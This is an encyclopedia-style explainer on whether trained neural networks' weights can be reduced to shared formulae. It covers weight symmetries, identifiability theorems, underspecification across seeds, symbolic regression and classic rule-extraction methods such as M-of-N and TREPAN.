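# Whether the learned weights of similar neural networks can be distilled into general formulae about a domain

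## What the question asks

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, and two networks trained on the same examples generally end up with different weights but give much the same answers. Researchers have therefore wondered whether what the networks have learned can be stated in a simpler form, such as an equation, a set of if-then rules or a short program, that would be the same whichever network one started from. Any such short, explicit description of a function counts as a formula here. The search predates today's large networks, and the first method for extracting rules from a network dates from 1988, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023).

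Scientists want such formulas because a network fitted to measurements may have learned a law that nobody has yet written down. Cranmer (2023), in *Symbolic Distillation of Neural Networks*, compares a network's weights to Kepler's third law of planetary motion, which fitted the observations long before Newton's theory of gravitation explained it. People who rely on a network also want formulas so they can check what it has learned, including any shortcuts that happen to work on the training data.

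The question combines three that are easy to confuse: whether the function that one network computes has a short formula, whether similar networks share that formula, and whether the formula is true of the domain, meaning the part of the world that the data came from. Answering yes to one does not settle the other two.

### The smallest case

A network with only two weights shows the difficulty. It multiplies its input x by w₁ and the result by w₂, so its output is y = w₂·w₁·x. Suppose every training example obeys y = 6x. Training may leave (w₁, w₂) at (2, 3), (1, 6) or (−2, −3). All three networks give identical outputs for every x, because the product w₁·w₂, which expresses the rule, is 6 in each. Someone who looked only at w₁ would find 2, 1 or −2, depending on the network, and would learn nothing about the domain.

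All three pairs give the same function computed, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a network carries out, whatever weights produce it. (A change that leaves this function as it was, such as doubling w₁ and halving w₂, is a weight symmetry.)

Why does one run end at (2, 3) and another at (1, 6)? Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case exactly. Training lowers the squared error, which here is proportional to (6 − w₁w₂)², by nudging each weight in the direction that reduces it. When the nudges are very small, the weights change at these rates:

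- w₁ changes in proportion to w₂·(6 − w₁w₂)
- w₂ changes in proportion to w₁·(6 − w₁w₂)

The product w₁w₂ moves steadily towards 6, where both rates fall to zero. Multiplying the first rate by w₁ and the second by w₂ gives equal results, so the two squares grow by equal amounts and w₁² − w₂² stays constant. The starting weights therefore determine the final ones. A run that starts at about (0, 2.24) has a difference of squares of −5 and ends at (2, 3), since 4 − 9 is also −5. A start at (0, −2.24) leads to (−2, −3), and a start at (0, 5.92) leads to (1, 6). If both weights start very close to zero, as is common in practice, the pair ends up near (2.45, 2.45) or its negative.

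### Layers, training and seeds

Real networks are larger and include nonlinear functions. In the standard layout that El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe, an input layer receives the data, one or more hidden layers process them, and an output layer gives the prediction. Each hidden layer consists of hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative sum with zero. The two-weight network has a single hidden unit, with w₁ leading in and w₂ leading out, and no nonlinear function, so it reduces to one multiplication. Saxe and colleagues point out that any network without nonlinear functions can be rewritten as a shallow one, however many layers it has. Networks with nonlinear functions usually cannot be simplified so easily, and finding a formula for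 them is a research problem.

The number of weights adds to the difficulty. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes a trained model as a particular setting of billions of weights. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has a trillion.

Training starts with random weights. It then repeatedly feeds in examples, measures how far the predictions are from the right answers, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves each weight a little that way. The order of the examples is usually random too. A single number, the seed, determines these random choices, and changing only the seed can produce quite different final weights.

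Networks can have very different weights and still compute nearly the same function. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares 15 runs with different random seeds, each of which trains a correction to the weights of a large network that otherwise stays frozen. Between two seeds, the corrections have a cosine similarity of 0.026, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet the changes they make to the network's predictions correlate at 0.934. Each correction is the product of two tables of numbers, one of which starts out random and barely changes during training, so the corrections from any two seeds would look unrelated regardless of what they compute. Comparing weights directly is therefore uninformative in a design like this, and the paper recommends comparing the activity inside the networks instead.

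### Which networks count as similar

In the narrowest sense, similar networks have the same design and training data but different random seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides language models of this kind, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Any disagreement between two of these networks of the same size comes from randomness in training, so if an extraction method gives a different rule for each seed, the domain can't explain the difference.

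Researchers can also train networks on different samples from one dataset. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) splits a set of images into random parts, or folds, and tests whether explanations of a network's answers stay stable as the training data vary. These explanations are scores for how much each part of an image mattered. They are much less than formulae, but the same reasoning applies to formulae. If the explanation for an image changes a lot when that image is added to or removed from the training set, it probably reflects the sample more than the subject. Stability is harder to achieve here than across random seeds, because the networks learn from slightly different data.

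In the widest sense, "similar" networks include those trained on different but related datasets or tasks. Their formulas should not be expected to be identical, but they can share a form. For example, a network trained on y = 6x and another trained on y = 7x share the form y = kx, where the constant k depends on the dataset. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) trained networks on four simulated systems of particles, with forces like those between electric charges, forces like those of springs, and repulsions that weaken with distance r as 1/r and as 1/r². No single force law covers all four systems, but in each one the total force on a particle is the sum of the forces from each of the others. The researchers had built this pairwise form into the networks' design, so finding it again would not be a discovery. The networks did have to learn the individual force laws.

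### What a formula could describe

For the two-weight network, y = 6x describes the function whether the weights are (2, 3) or (1, 6). A description of the procedure must also include the intermediate step. The first network doubles its input and then triples the result, while the second multiplies by one and then by six. These are the same procedure if it is described only as two successive multiplications, but not if the description also specifies the factors.

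*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over whether networks learn the same thing to comparisons that mix up levels of description. It uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the method it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the method. Two networks can solve the same problem with different parts, and researchers who look at different levels will then report opposite findings about the same pair.

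The level also determines what access a researcher needs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish measures that compare networks' outputs from measures that compare the activity of their inner layers, and they note that similar outputs can come from dissimilar inner activity. Comparing outputs often requires only black-box access, the ability to send a network inputs and read its answers. A claim about procedure generally requires white-box access, which lets the researcher inspect the weights.

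A formula can also describe the weights themselves. In the small example, every successfully trained copy of the network lies on the curve w₁·w₂ = 6. Another formula is that w₁² − w₂² stays constant during training, and the value of that constant determines where on the curve a given run will stop. The 6 comes from the data, but the constancy of w₁² − w₂² comes from the training procedure and would hold even if the data had obeyed y = 7x. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, propose treating the many trained networks now publicly available as a new kind of data, and they observe that weights reflect a network's design and the course of its training as well as its task. A regularity across thousands of networks may therefore be real but unrelated to the domain.

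### Four tests for a formula

In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed judging rules extracted from neural networks by their fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, and these criteria have been standard in rule extraction since. They also work for equations and programs, with one adjustment to the accuracy criterion.

**Fidelity** is agreement with the network that the formula came from. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines it as 1 minus the probability that the rules and the network give different answers on a test case. For numerical outputs, it is how close the two outputs are. A perfectly faithful formula therefore repeats all of the network's mistakes. Zhou points out that when the network gets a test case wrong, the rules cannot be both faithful and correct. Several groups had found that their extracted rules predicted new cases better than the original network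 did, and pushing those rules towards complete fidelity would have made them less accurate. Zhou concludes that people who want a good, readable predictor should ignore fidelity, and that people who want to know how the network works should ignore accuracy. The choice is harder for anyone hoping to learn about a domain from a network, since a formula that predicts better than its network may do so partly because the extraction method is biased towards simple answers.

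**Agreement between networks** concerns whether different networks yield the same formula. The 1995 checklist has a mild version, called consistency, which requires only that rules from separate training runs classify the test cases alike, even if the rules look quite different. A stricter version requires the same written form, with constants that match to within some margin.

Without a requirement of **shortness**, the question would be trivial, because a trained network is already an equation, though an enormously long one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a step-by-step trace of everything a network calculates for a given input always exists, and formally proves that the network gives that output, but is seldom concise or illuminating. The length of if-then rules is usually measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions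 in each. For equations, the program PySR counts the symbols: y = 6x has three, which are the 6, the x and the multiplication. PySR performs symbolic regression, a search for a short equation that fits given inputs and outputs. More accurate equations tend to be longer, so PySR returns a range, from short and rough to long and exact, and the user can pick one. A little inaccuracy is often worth accepting for a simpler equation. Tan and colleagues cite Newton's F = ma, which would be harder to understand if it included drag and relativity.

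**Truth about the domain** is the hardest to establish. The usual stand-in is accuracy on data the network never saw in training, which can be badly misleading. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) describes a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One method learned if-then rules directly from the patient records, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher, so the rule would favour sending home patients who need to be admitted. Testing it on further patients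 from the same records wouldn't expose the problem, because those asthmatics had received intensive care too.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. Nobody extracted the asthma rule from them, but the researchers assumed the networks had learned it too. Logistic regression, a simpler model in the same study, is a clearer example. It amounts to a network with no hidden layer and one weight for each input, so anyone can read its formula directly from the weights with perfect fidelity. Its weight for asthma was negative, meaning lower risk. Agreement between models did not prevent the error either. About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and found the same pattern.

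The researchers could correct the logistic regression by changing one weight. They also knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks, but they kept the networks out of the planned trial because they couldn't tell what other patterns like it the networks had learned.

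## What a network's weights do and do not determine

In the two-weight network, doubling one weight and halving the other did not change the output. Larger networks also have weights that can be changed without affecting the output. Mathematicians have studied the extent of this freedom in some detail and proved theorems about when a network's function determines its weights. These theorems do not cover whether the training data determine the function, or whether the function has only one good formula.

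### Changes that leave the function alone

A hidden unit with one input x contributes a·σ(bx + c) to the output, where b is the incoming weight, c is a constant known as the bias, σ is the nonlinear function and a is the outgoing weight. With one hidden layer, the output is the sum of these contributions, plus a constant. Three changes to the weights have no effect on it:

- Reordering the units. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so a layer of n hidden units has n! equivalent arrangements.
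- Flipping signs, if σ is tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a·tanh(bx + c) equals (−a)·tanh(−bx − c). Each unit can be flipped or not, which gives 2ⁿ versions.
- Rescaling, if σ is ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive k, a·ReLU(bx + c) equals (a/k)·ReLU(kbx + kc), so every unit has infinitely many versions.

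A layer of ten tanh units therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent weight settings. In a classifier, adding the same constant to the score of every class also leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, a last-layer symmetry that Han and colleagues include in their survey. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have still more symmetries because they contain attention heads, which pass information between the words of a text. According to *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026), any invertible linear transformation of a head's output is a symmetry if the next weights undo it.

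These symmetries make it risky to look for what similar networks share by averaging their weights. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of x, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Their incoming weights are (1, −1), and both outgoing weights are 1. Another training run might produce the same two units in the opposite order, with incoming weights (−1, 1). Averaging the two networks gives incoming weights of (0, 0), so the output is zero for every x.

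Putting the units in the same order first would prevent this, although matching units is harder in real trained networks. Rescaling can also make averaging fail. A network with incoming weights (2, −0.5) and outgoing weights (0.5, 2) also computes |x|, but averaging it with the original gives a network that computes 1.125|x|. It is better to compare the product of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which is 1 for one unit and −1 for the other in all three networks that compute |x|, just as w₁·w₂ was always 6 in the two-weight case.

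### When the function fixes the weights

Identifiability theorems give conditions under which two networks that compute the same function can differ only by these symmetries.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that two tanh networks with one hidden layer and the same number of hidden units compute the same function if and only if reordering and sign flips of the hidden units turn one into the other. The theorem applies only if neither network has any of four defects. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) restates it for a single input, where the defects are a unit with an outgoing weight of zero, a unit with an incoming weight of zero, two units with the same incoming weight and bias, and two units whose incoming weights and biases are exact negatives of each other. Sussmann also showed that a network has at least one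 of these defects exactly when a smaller network could compute the same function.

Random weights have zero probability of producing such a defect, but training isn't random. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that learning may favour networks with redundant units because they are simple solutions. A large network that has learned a short rule may well have more units than it needs. Two duplicate units with outgoing weights of 2 and 3, for instance, could equally have 1 and 4, because only the sum affects the output. Farrugia-Roberts gives a procedure that removes this ambiguity by merging or deleting redundant units, flipping signs until the incoming weights are positive, and sorting the units. Two networks compute the same function if and only if the procedure reduces them to the same weights.

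*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, by Fefferman and Markel, extended the result to tanh networks with any number of layers. It requires all the weights and biases to be nonzero, and the biases within a layer to differ in absolute value. The ratio between two weights leaving the same unit also cannot be one of certain simple fractions. Two networks that meet these conditions and have the same outputs must have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer, and the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. The proof treats the input as a complex number. The tanh function becomes infinite at evenly spaced points in the complex plane, and each further layer adds new infinities that cluster around the old ones. The number of levels of clustering gives the number of layers, and the spacing gives the weights.

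The graph of a ReLU network with two inputs looks like a folded sheet of paper, with folds where hidden units switch on or off. Rolnick and Körding's *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) showed how to read the weights from these folds. A unit in the first hidden layer makes a straight fold, whose equation gives the unit's weights and bias apart from their scale and sign. Folds from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two units.

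Their theorem shows that every hidden layer can be recovered, up to reordering and rescaling its units, if the network's slope changes at every fold and the folds of every two connected units cross. It holds for all such networks except a set with probability zero. The accompanying algorithm finds the folds by querying the network, so it needs only black-box access. In experiments it recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

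Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, prove a theorem about ReLU network designs with one output, at least two units in every hidden layer, and no layer wider than the one before. For each such design, they construct a network whose function determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling, among all non-degenerate networks of that design. Other networks of the same design may have additional symmetries, so the theorem is narrower than the claim it is often cited for, that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries of ReLU networks.

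Many ReLU networks have hidden symmetries, which are ways to change the weights, other than reordering or rescaling units, without changing the function the network computes. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes several ways they arise. One involves two units in consecutive layers that are never active together. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(w·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1), where w is negative. When x is positive, the sum inside is negative and the unit outputs zero. When x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero, so w has no effect. The unit therefore gives the same output for every input whether w is −1 or −500. Grigsby and colleagues also tested networks with random, untrained weights. The probability of having no hidden symmetries appeared to fall towards 0 as they added layers, and to rise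 towards 1 as they increased the number of inputs and the width of the layers together.

Three papers from 2026 fill in much of the remaining picture:

- Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every design with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings without hidden symmetries. The number of independent ways to vary the function is then at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, since each unit's scale is arbitrary. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output has 25 weights and biases, so the maximum is 19. They also find networks with hidden symmetries even though no unit can be removed, which Sussmann's theorem rules out for tanh networks with one hidden layer.
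- Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe all the symmetries of typical networks in one family with two hidden layers, and give a fast algorithm for deciding whether two of them compute the same function. In some of their examples, each pair of neighbouring layers looks free of hidden symmetries but the whole network is not.
- *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a complete set of symmetries for deep ReLU networks, including ones that span three or more layers.

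Less is known about transformers. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* listed the identifiability of deep networks with nonlinear attention as an open problem. In October 2026, *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* made progress on one form of attention, but part of its analysis does not yet extend to layers with several heads. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a weaker result that applies more widely. Under standard conditions, if two models behave identically, an invertible linear transformation plus a constant shift converts one model's final-layer activity into the other's.

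The identifiability theorems imply that if two networks of the same design meet the conditions and compute exactly the same function, they also go through the same steps, apart from the order and scale of their units. This is useful for anyone who wants a formula for a network's procedure, because any real difference in procedure would change the output for some input. However, trained networks usually agree only approximately, and Phuong and Lampert point out that whether networks with nearly the same function have nearly the same weights is a separate question.

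### What the training data leave open

All these theorems assume that the function is known for every input, or at least throughout some continuous region, but a training set contains only a finite number of inputs. If every training example has a positive x and obeys y = x, then x, |x| and ReLU(x) all fit perfectly, and new test examples with positive x would not distinguish them. Which one a network learns depends on the training method's inductive bias, meaning the kind of function it tends towards when several fit the data. Networks trained in the same way share much of this bias, so they may all settle on |x| even if the domain follows y = x.

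Networks that differ only in their random seed disagree on some inputs even within the range of the data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and changed only the seed. The networks' accuracy on the test photographs averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. But 36.2% of the networks classified one test photograph correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly.

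To test whether some of the networks were better than others, Jordan split the test photographs into two halves and picked the quarter of the networks that did best on one half. On the other half, these networks beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points, so almost all of their advantage on the first half was luck. The networks were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. A formula that perfectly matched one of them would therefore misdescribe many of the others on photographs like these.

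Differences between training runs can matter more when networks are tested on data from a different source than their training data. Jordan found real variation in accuracy between runs on test images of this kind. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call the general problem underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently in use. They found examples in areas including medical imaging and language processing.

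Simple formulae have the same problem. Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) gives the example of choosing five predictors out of thirty for a linear equation. There are 142,506 possible choices, and several of the resulting equations may fit almost equally well but differ in which variables they include as important. Requiring a short formula would not help to choose between these equations, since they are all the same length.

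### Several formulae for one network

Even when a network is fully known, more than one formula may describe what it has learned. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*, shows why this happens with classifiers. A network that decides whether a point (x, y) lies outside a circle could use the squared distance from the centre, x² + y², the distance itself, or the exponential of either. Each is an invertible function of the others, so they contain the same information and give the same answers once the threshold is adjusted to match. In general, if the decision depends on a quantity g, the network may compute φ(g), where φ is an invertible function that is long, complicated and of no interest. Symbolic regression on the network's raw output would then have to reproduce φ as well as g.

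Wetzel's solution uses gradients. The gradient of a function at a point gives the direction in which the function rises fastest. By the chain rule, the gradient of φ(g) is φ′(g) times the gradient of g, so the two are parallel everywhere. For example, the gradients of the distance and the squared distance both point straight out from the centre. Wetzel searches for a short equation whose gradients are parallel to the network's, which removes φ without identifying it. The proof requires smooth functions and a domain without holes, and Wetzel advises against ReLU units because their sharp corners distort the gradients.

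The method identifies g only up to an invertible transformation, so two networks still agree if one yields distance and the other yields squared distance. The method is also limited in what it can establish about the domain, because different formulae can give the same labels. In the circle example, the labels depend only on whether x² + y² is greater than 1, and (x² + y² − 1)(1 + x²) is positive for exactly the same points. That expression is not a function of distance alone, so a network that used it would classify every point correctly but yield a different formula.

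There are more formulas to choose from when a formula has to describe the network's procedure. Take the logical function "exactly one of A and B is true". One procedure checks that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Another checks for A without B, then for B without A. The two procedures always give the same answer and differ only in their intermediate steps.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and searched exhaustively for explanations of their behaviour. In some searches they looked for circuits, parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and then worked out what each circuit did. In others they started from candidate algorithms and looked for matching activity in the network. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations,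 and several algorithms could match the same network. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* cites this non-uniqueness as a separate problem from recovering weights. A network can have more than one explanation even when its weights are fully known. This non-uniqueness also bears on the rival accounts of how networks do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces.

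To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers often pair each variable in the algorithm with a pattern of activity in the network. They then change the pattern and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the pairing can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to a language model with random weights that could not do the task, so the match came from the pairing. A claim that a network follows an algorithm therefore depends on limiting how complex the pairing can be, much as a claim to have found a formula depends on limiting the formula's length.

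### The cost of finding a short formula

Even if a short formula exists, it may be very hard to find. Mostefa Golea proved in 1996 that finding the smallest set of if-then rules equivalent to a trained network is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large cases. Virgolin and Pissis proved in 2022 that symbolic regression is also NP-hard. Both results concern the worst case, and a short description may be much easier to find for networks that have learned something simple.

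*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) looks for conditions that make the problem easy. It adapts a standard definition of learning, "probably approximately correct" (PAC). A PAC-distillation algorithm receives a trained network, including its weights, and some typical inputs. It must return a simpler model and guarantee its fidelity, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ the model disagrees with the network on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.

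The simplest case is a rule that depends on only k of d yes-or-no inputs. Learning such a rule from noisy examples is thought to take at least about dᵏ steps, which is 10¹⁵ for five relevant inputs out of a thousand. Once a network has learned the rule, an algorithm can extract it without access to the weights, by querying the network on inputs it chooses. The number of queries grows only as k·log d + 2ᵏ·log(1/δ), which for the same example is a few hundred, up to a constant factor. Boix-Adserà concludes that it can make sense to use the computing power to train a network and then extract the rule with little computation.

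Decision trees are harder to extract. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answers, that leads to an output. Finding a small tree that matches a network is NP-hard with black-box access alone. Boix-Adserà proves that white-box access makes it feasible if the network computes a small tree exactly and its hidden units represent the tree's intermediate steps in a simple way. For example, if the tree tests x₁ and then x₃, some weighted sum of the hidden units' activity must equal 1 when x₁ is true and x₃ is false, and 0 otherwise. The same must hold for every path that starts at the top of the tree, and the weights in these sums must not be too large.

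The algorithm uses this structure to search for the tree's paths, testing whether a weighted sum of hidden activity can reproduce each candidate. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, the size of the tree and the other quantities involved. For other distributions it also grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, so the method is then practical only for shallow trees. Boix-Adserà used it to extract trees from deep networks trained on data generated by a decision tree. Many other studies suggest that trained networks often represent meaningful features as weighted sums, but the algorithm can find a small tree only if the network has learned one.

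Another theorem shows that about log(1/δ)/ε example inputs are enough, however large the two classes of models are, whenever the simpler class can match every network in the original class as closely as desired. For 99% fidelity with 99% confidence, that is about 460 examples, again up to a constant factor. The theorem does not provide a fast way to find the matching model. High fidelity also does not guarantee that repeated extractions will produce the same formula. Boix-Adserà cites work showing that distillation needs a significant amount of data before separate trials on the same network consistently return the same model.

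## If-then rules extracted from trained networks

Researchers were extracting if-then rules from trained networks long before anyone had a theory of when it should work. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on extraction methods. Many of the papers date from the 1990s, and most of the methods suit networks with few hidden layers. The two main kinds of method are decompositional and pedagogical. Decompositional methods write a rule for each hidden unit and each output unit, then combine these into rules that lead from the inputs to the output, which requires white-box access. Pedagogical methods need only black-box access, because they feed the network inputs, record its outputs and learn rules that reproduce them.

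### Reading rules from the weights

Suppose a unit has four inputs, A, B, C and D, each of which is 1 if true and 0 if false. Their weights are 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 0.2, and the unit switches on when the weighted sum is greater than 6. One way to turn this into rules is to list every small set of inputs that is enough to switch the unit on: A and B, A and C, or B and C. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, call this SUBSET. In principle it can reproduce a network's behaviour exactly, but the lists soon become unmanageable. A unit that switches on when any 5 of its 10 equally weighted inputs are true takes 252 rules.

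Towell and Shavlik noticed that the lists often amounted to counting, so in the early 1990s they developed a method that searches directly for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true". For the unit above, it works like this:

1. Group weights of similar size. The weights 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 form one group, and 0.2 is on its own.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average. A, B and C now all have a weight of 4.0.
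3. Remove any group that cannot affect whether the unit switches on. A, B and C can add up to 0, 4, 8 or 12, and an extra 0.2 never takes the sum past 6, so D goes.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, to make up for the changes so far. Here the threshold can stay at 6.
5. Write the unit as a rule. It switches on if 4.0 times the number of true conditions among A, B and C is greater than 6.
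6. Remove the numbers where possible. Since 6 ÷ 4.0 is 1.5, the rule becomes "at least 2 of A, B, C".

In real networks, simple arithmetic often can't determine which groups to remove in step 3. The method then checks the training examples and removes any group that none of them needs for a correct answer. This causes no new errors on the training examples, but it may on others.

The method also assumes that every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off and has a recognisable meaning. Towell and Shavlik met these assumptions by starting from experts' existing rules, which could be incomplete or wrong. A program called KBANN translated the rules into a network's starting weights, with one unit for each concept. Training then adjusted the weights, and extraction turned the trained network back into rules.

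They tested this on two tasks with DNA sequences, recognising promoters (the stretches where a cell begins copying a gene) and finding splice junctions (the boundaries of the pieces that a cell cuts out of the copy). The original rules classified only 50% and 61% of the examples correctly. On examples that the networks had not seen, the extracted M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the trained networks, while the SUBSET rules were significantly less accurate. In earlier tests the M-of-N rules had been more accurate than the networks. When Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved to match the rules, whose accuracy hardly changed. This supports their explanation that extraction discards some of what a network has learned from chance patterns in the training data.

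For promoters, the method reduced a network with 3,000 connections to nine rules. Four of these were still weighted sums, with up to seven terms. The network had learned to ignore many of the experts' original rules, and EITHER, a program that edits rules without a neural network, dropped the same ones. Towell and Shavlik concluded that the deletions reflected the data and not their method. The agreement between the two programs is reasonable evidence about the domain, although both began with the same rules and examples.

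Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that networks with random starting weights violate the method's assumptions. In the mid-1990s, Thrun argued more broadly that methods for turning each unit into a rule often depend on special training, starting weights or network designs, so they do not apply to networks in general.

Alexander and Mozer's *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* removed the need for expert rules, though units still had to be nearly on or off. The method compares a unit's weights with templates, the weights an ideal unit would have if it followed a given rule. The template for "at least 2 of A, B, C" has weights (p, p, p, 0) and a threshold of 1.5p, where p can be any positive number. The method picks the p that brings the template closest to the real weights, which is 4 in the example. It then measures the remaining gap as the squared distance between the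 two, divided by the sum of the squares of the real weights and threshold. The gap is about 0.07% for this template and 6.2% for the next best, "all of A, B and C".

A unit with 20 inputs could follow any of more than 46 billion M-of-N rules, because each condition can be negated. Alexander proved in a 1994 master's thesis that when the inputs are coded as −1 and +1, only 110 templates need checking, since the best template for given values of M and N always uses the N largest weights.

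On one artificial task, the correct answer was yes if exactly two of six attributes had their first value. After the network was trained on 169 examples, one hidden unit yielded the rule "at least 2 of the six" and another yielded "at least 3". The output unit combined them as "at least 2 but not 3", and these rules classified all 432 test cases correctly. The combined rule matches the known formula, in a form that a person might well have chosen.

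Results on real data were mixed. Rules that predicted the party of members of Congress from their votes were right 95.9% of the time, against 95.7% for the networks, and rules for diagnosing breast tumours scored 95.2% against 95.8%. But rules for identifying DNA promoters scored only 87.6%, against 94.2% for the network. The method had reduced that network to one "at least 5 of" rule. Towell and Shavlik's rules for the same task were far longer, with a reported accuracy of 93–96%.

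### Querying the network

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* takes the pedagogical approach with an algorithm, TREPAN, that grows a decision tree from a network's answers. Programs that learn trees directly from data run short of examples as a tree grows, because each question splits the examples between more branches. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating more cases at each point in the tree. These cases satisfy all the conditions leading to that point, and the network classifies them. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 cases, real and generated, before choosing a question. The questions can take the M-of-N form.

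TREPAN extends the tree where this could improve fidelity most. It scores each unfinished branch by multiplying the fraction of cases that reach the branch by the fraction of those on which the tree and the network disagree. If 20% of cases reach a branch and the tree disagrees with the network on 30% of them, the branch scores 0.06. TREPAN would extend it before a branch that 50% of cases reach but where the disagreement is only 5%, which scores 0.025. A branch stops growing when almost all its cases belong to one class. The user can also limit the size of the tree, and Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 questions.

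They compared the trees with the original networks and with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees from data:

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

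TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer questions. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had 10 on average and C4.5's had 155.

The promoter results show why accuracy is a poor guide to fidelity. The tree is only 3 percentage points less accurate than the network, but the two disagree on 14.3% of cases. Because there are only two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The network alone was therefore right on about 8.7% of cases, and the tree alone on about 5.7%.

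TREPAN works with any kind of network, and with other kinds of model. But when it invents cases, it draws the value of each feature separately, so a case can combine values that never occur together in reality. The network's answer to such a case may reflect its inductive bias more than the domain.

### Deep networks

With more hidden layers, decompositional methods have to link the output to the inputs through several sets of rules. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen introduced one such method, DeepRED, in 2016. It works backwards through the layers, as does the method in *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026). Trieu and Son illustrate the process with a network that learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second.

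They ran C5.0, a successor to C4.5, on the activity of the second hidden layer and found that the output is 0 when one unit's activity is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise. They then ran it on the first hidden layer and found that this condition holds when the activity of one unit there is either at most 0.223 or greater than 0.746. Running it on the inputs showed that this unit's activity is at most 0.223 when both inputs are 0, and greater than 0.746 when both are 1. Together, the rules give an output of 0 when the inputs are equal and 1 when they differ. Another training run would probably produce different thresholds, but combining the rules removes the thresholds and leaves the correct formula.

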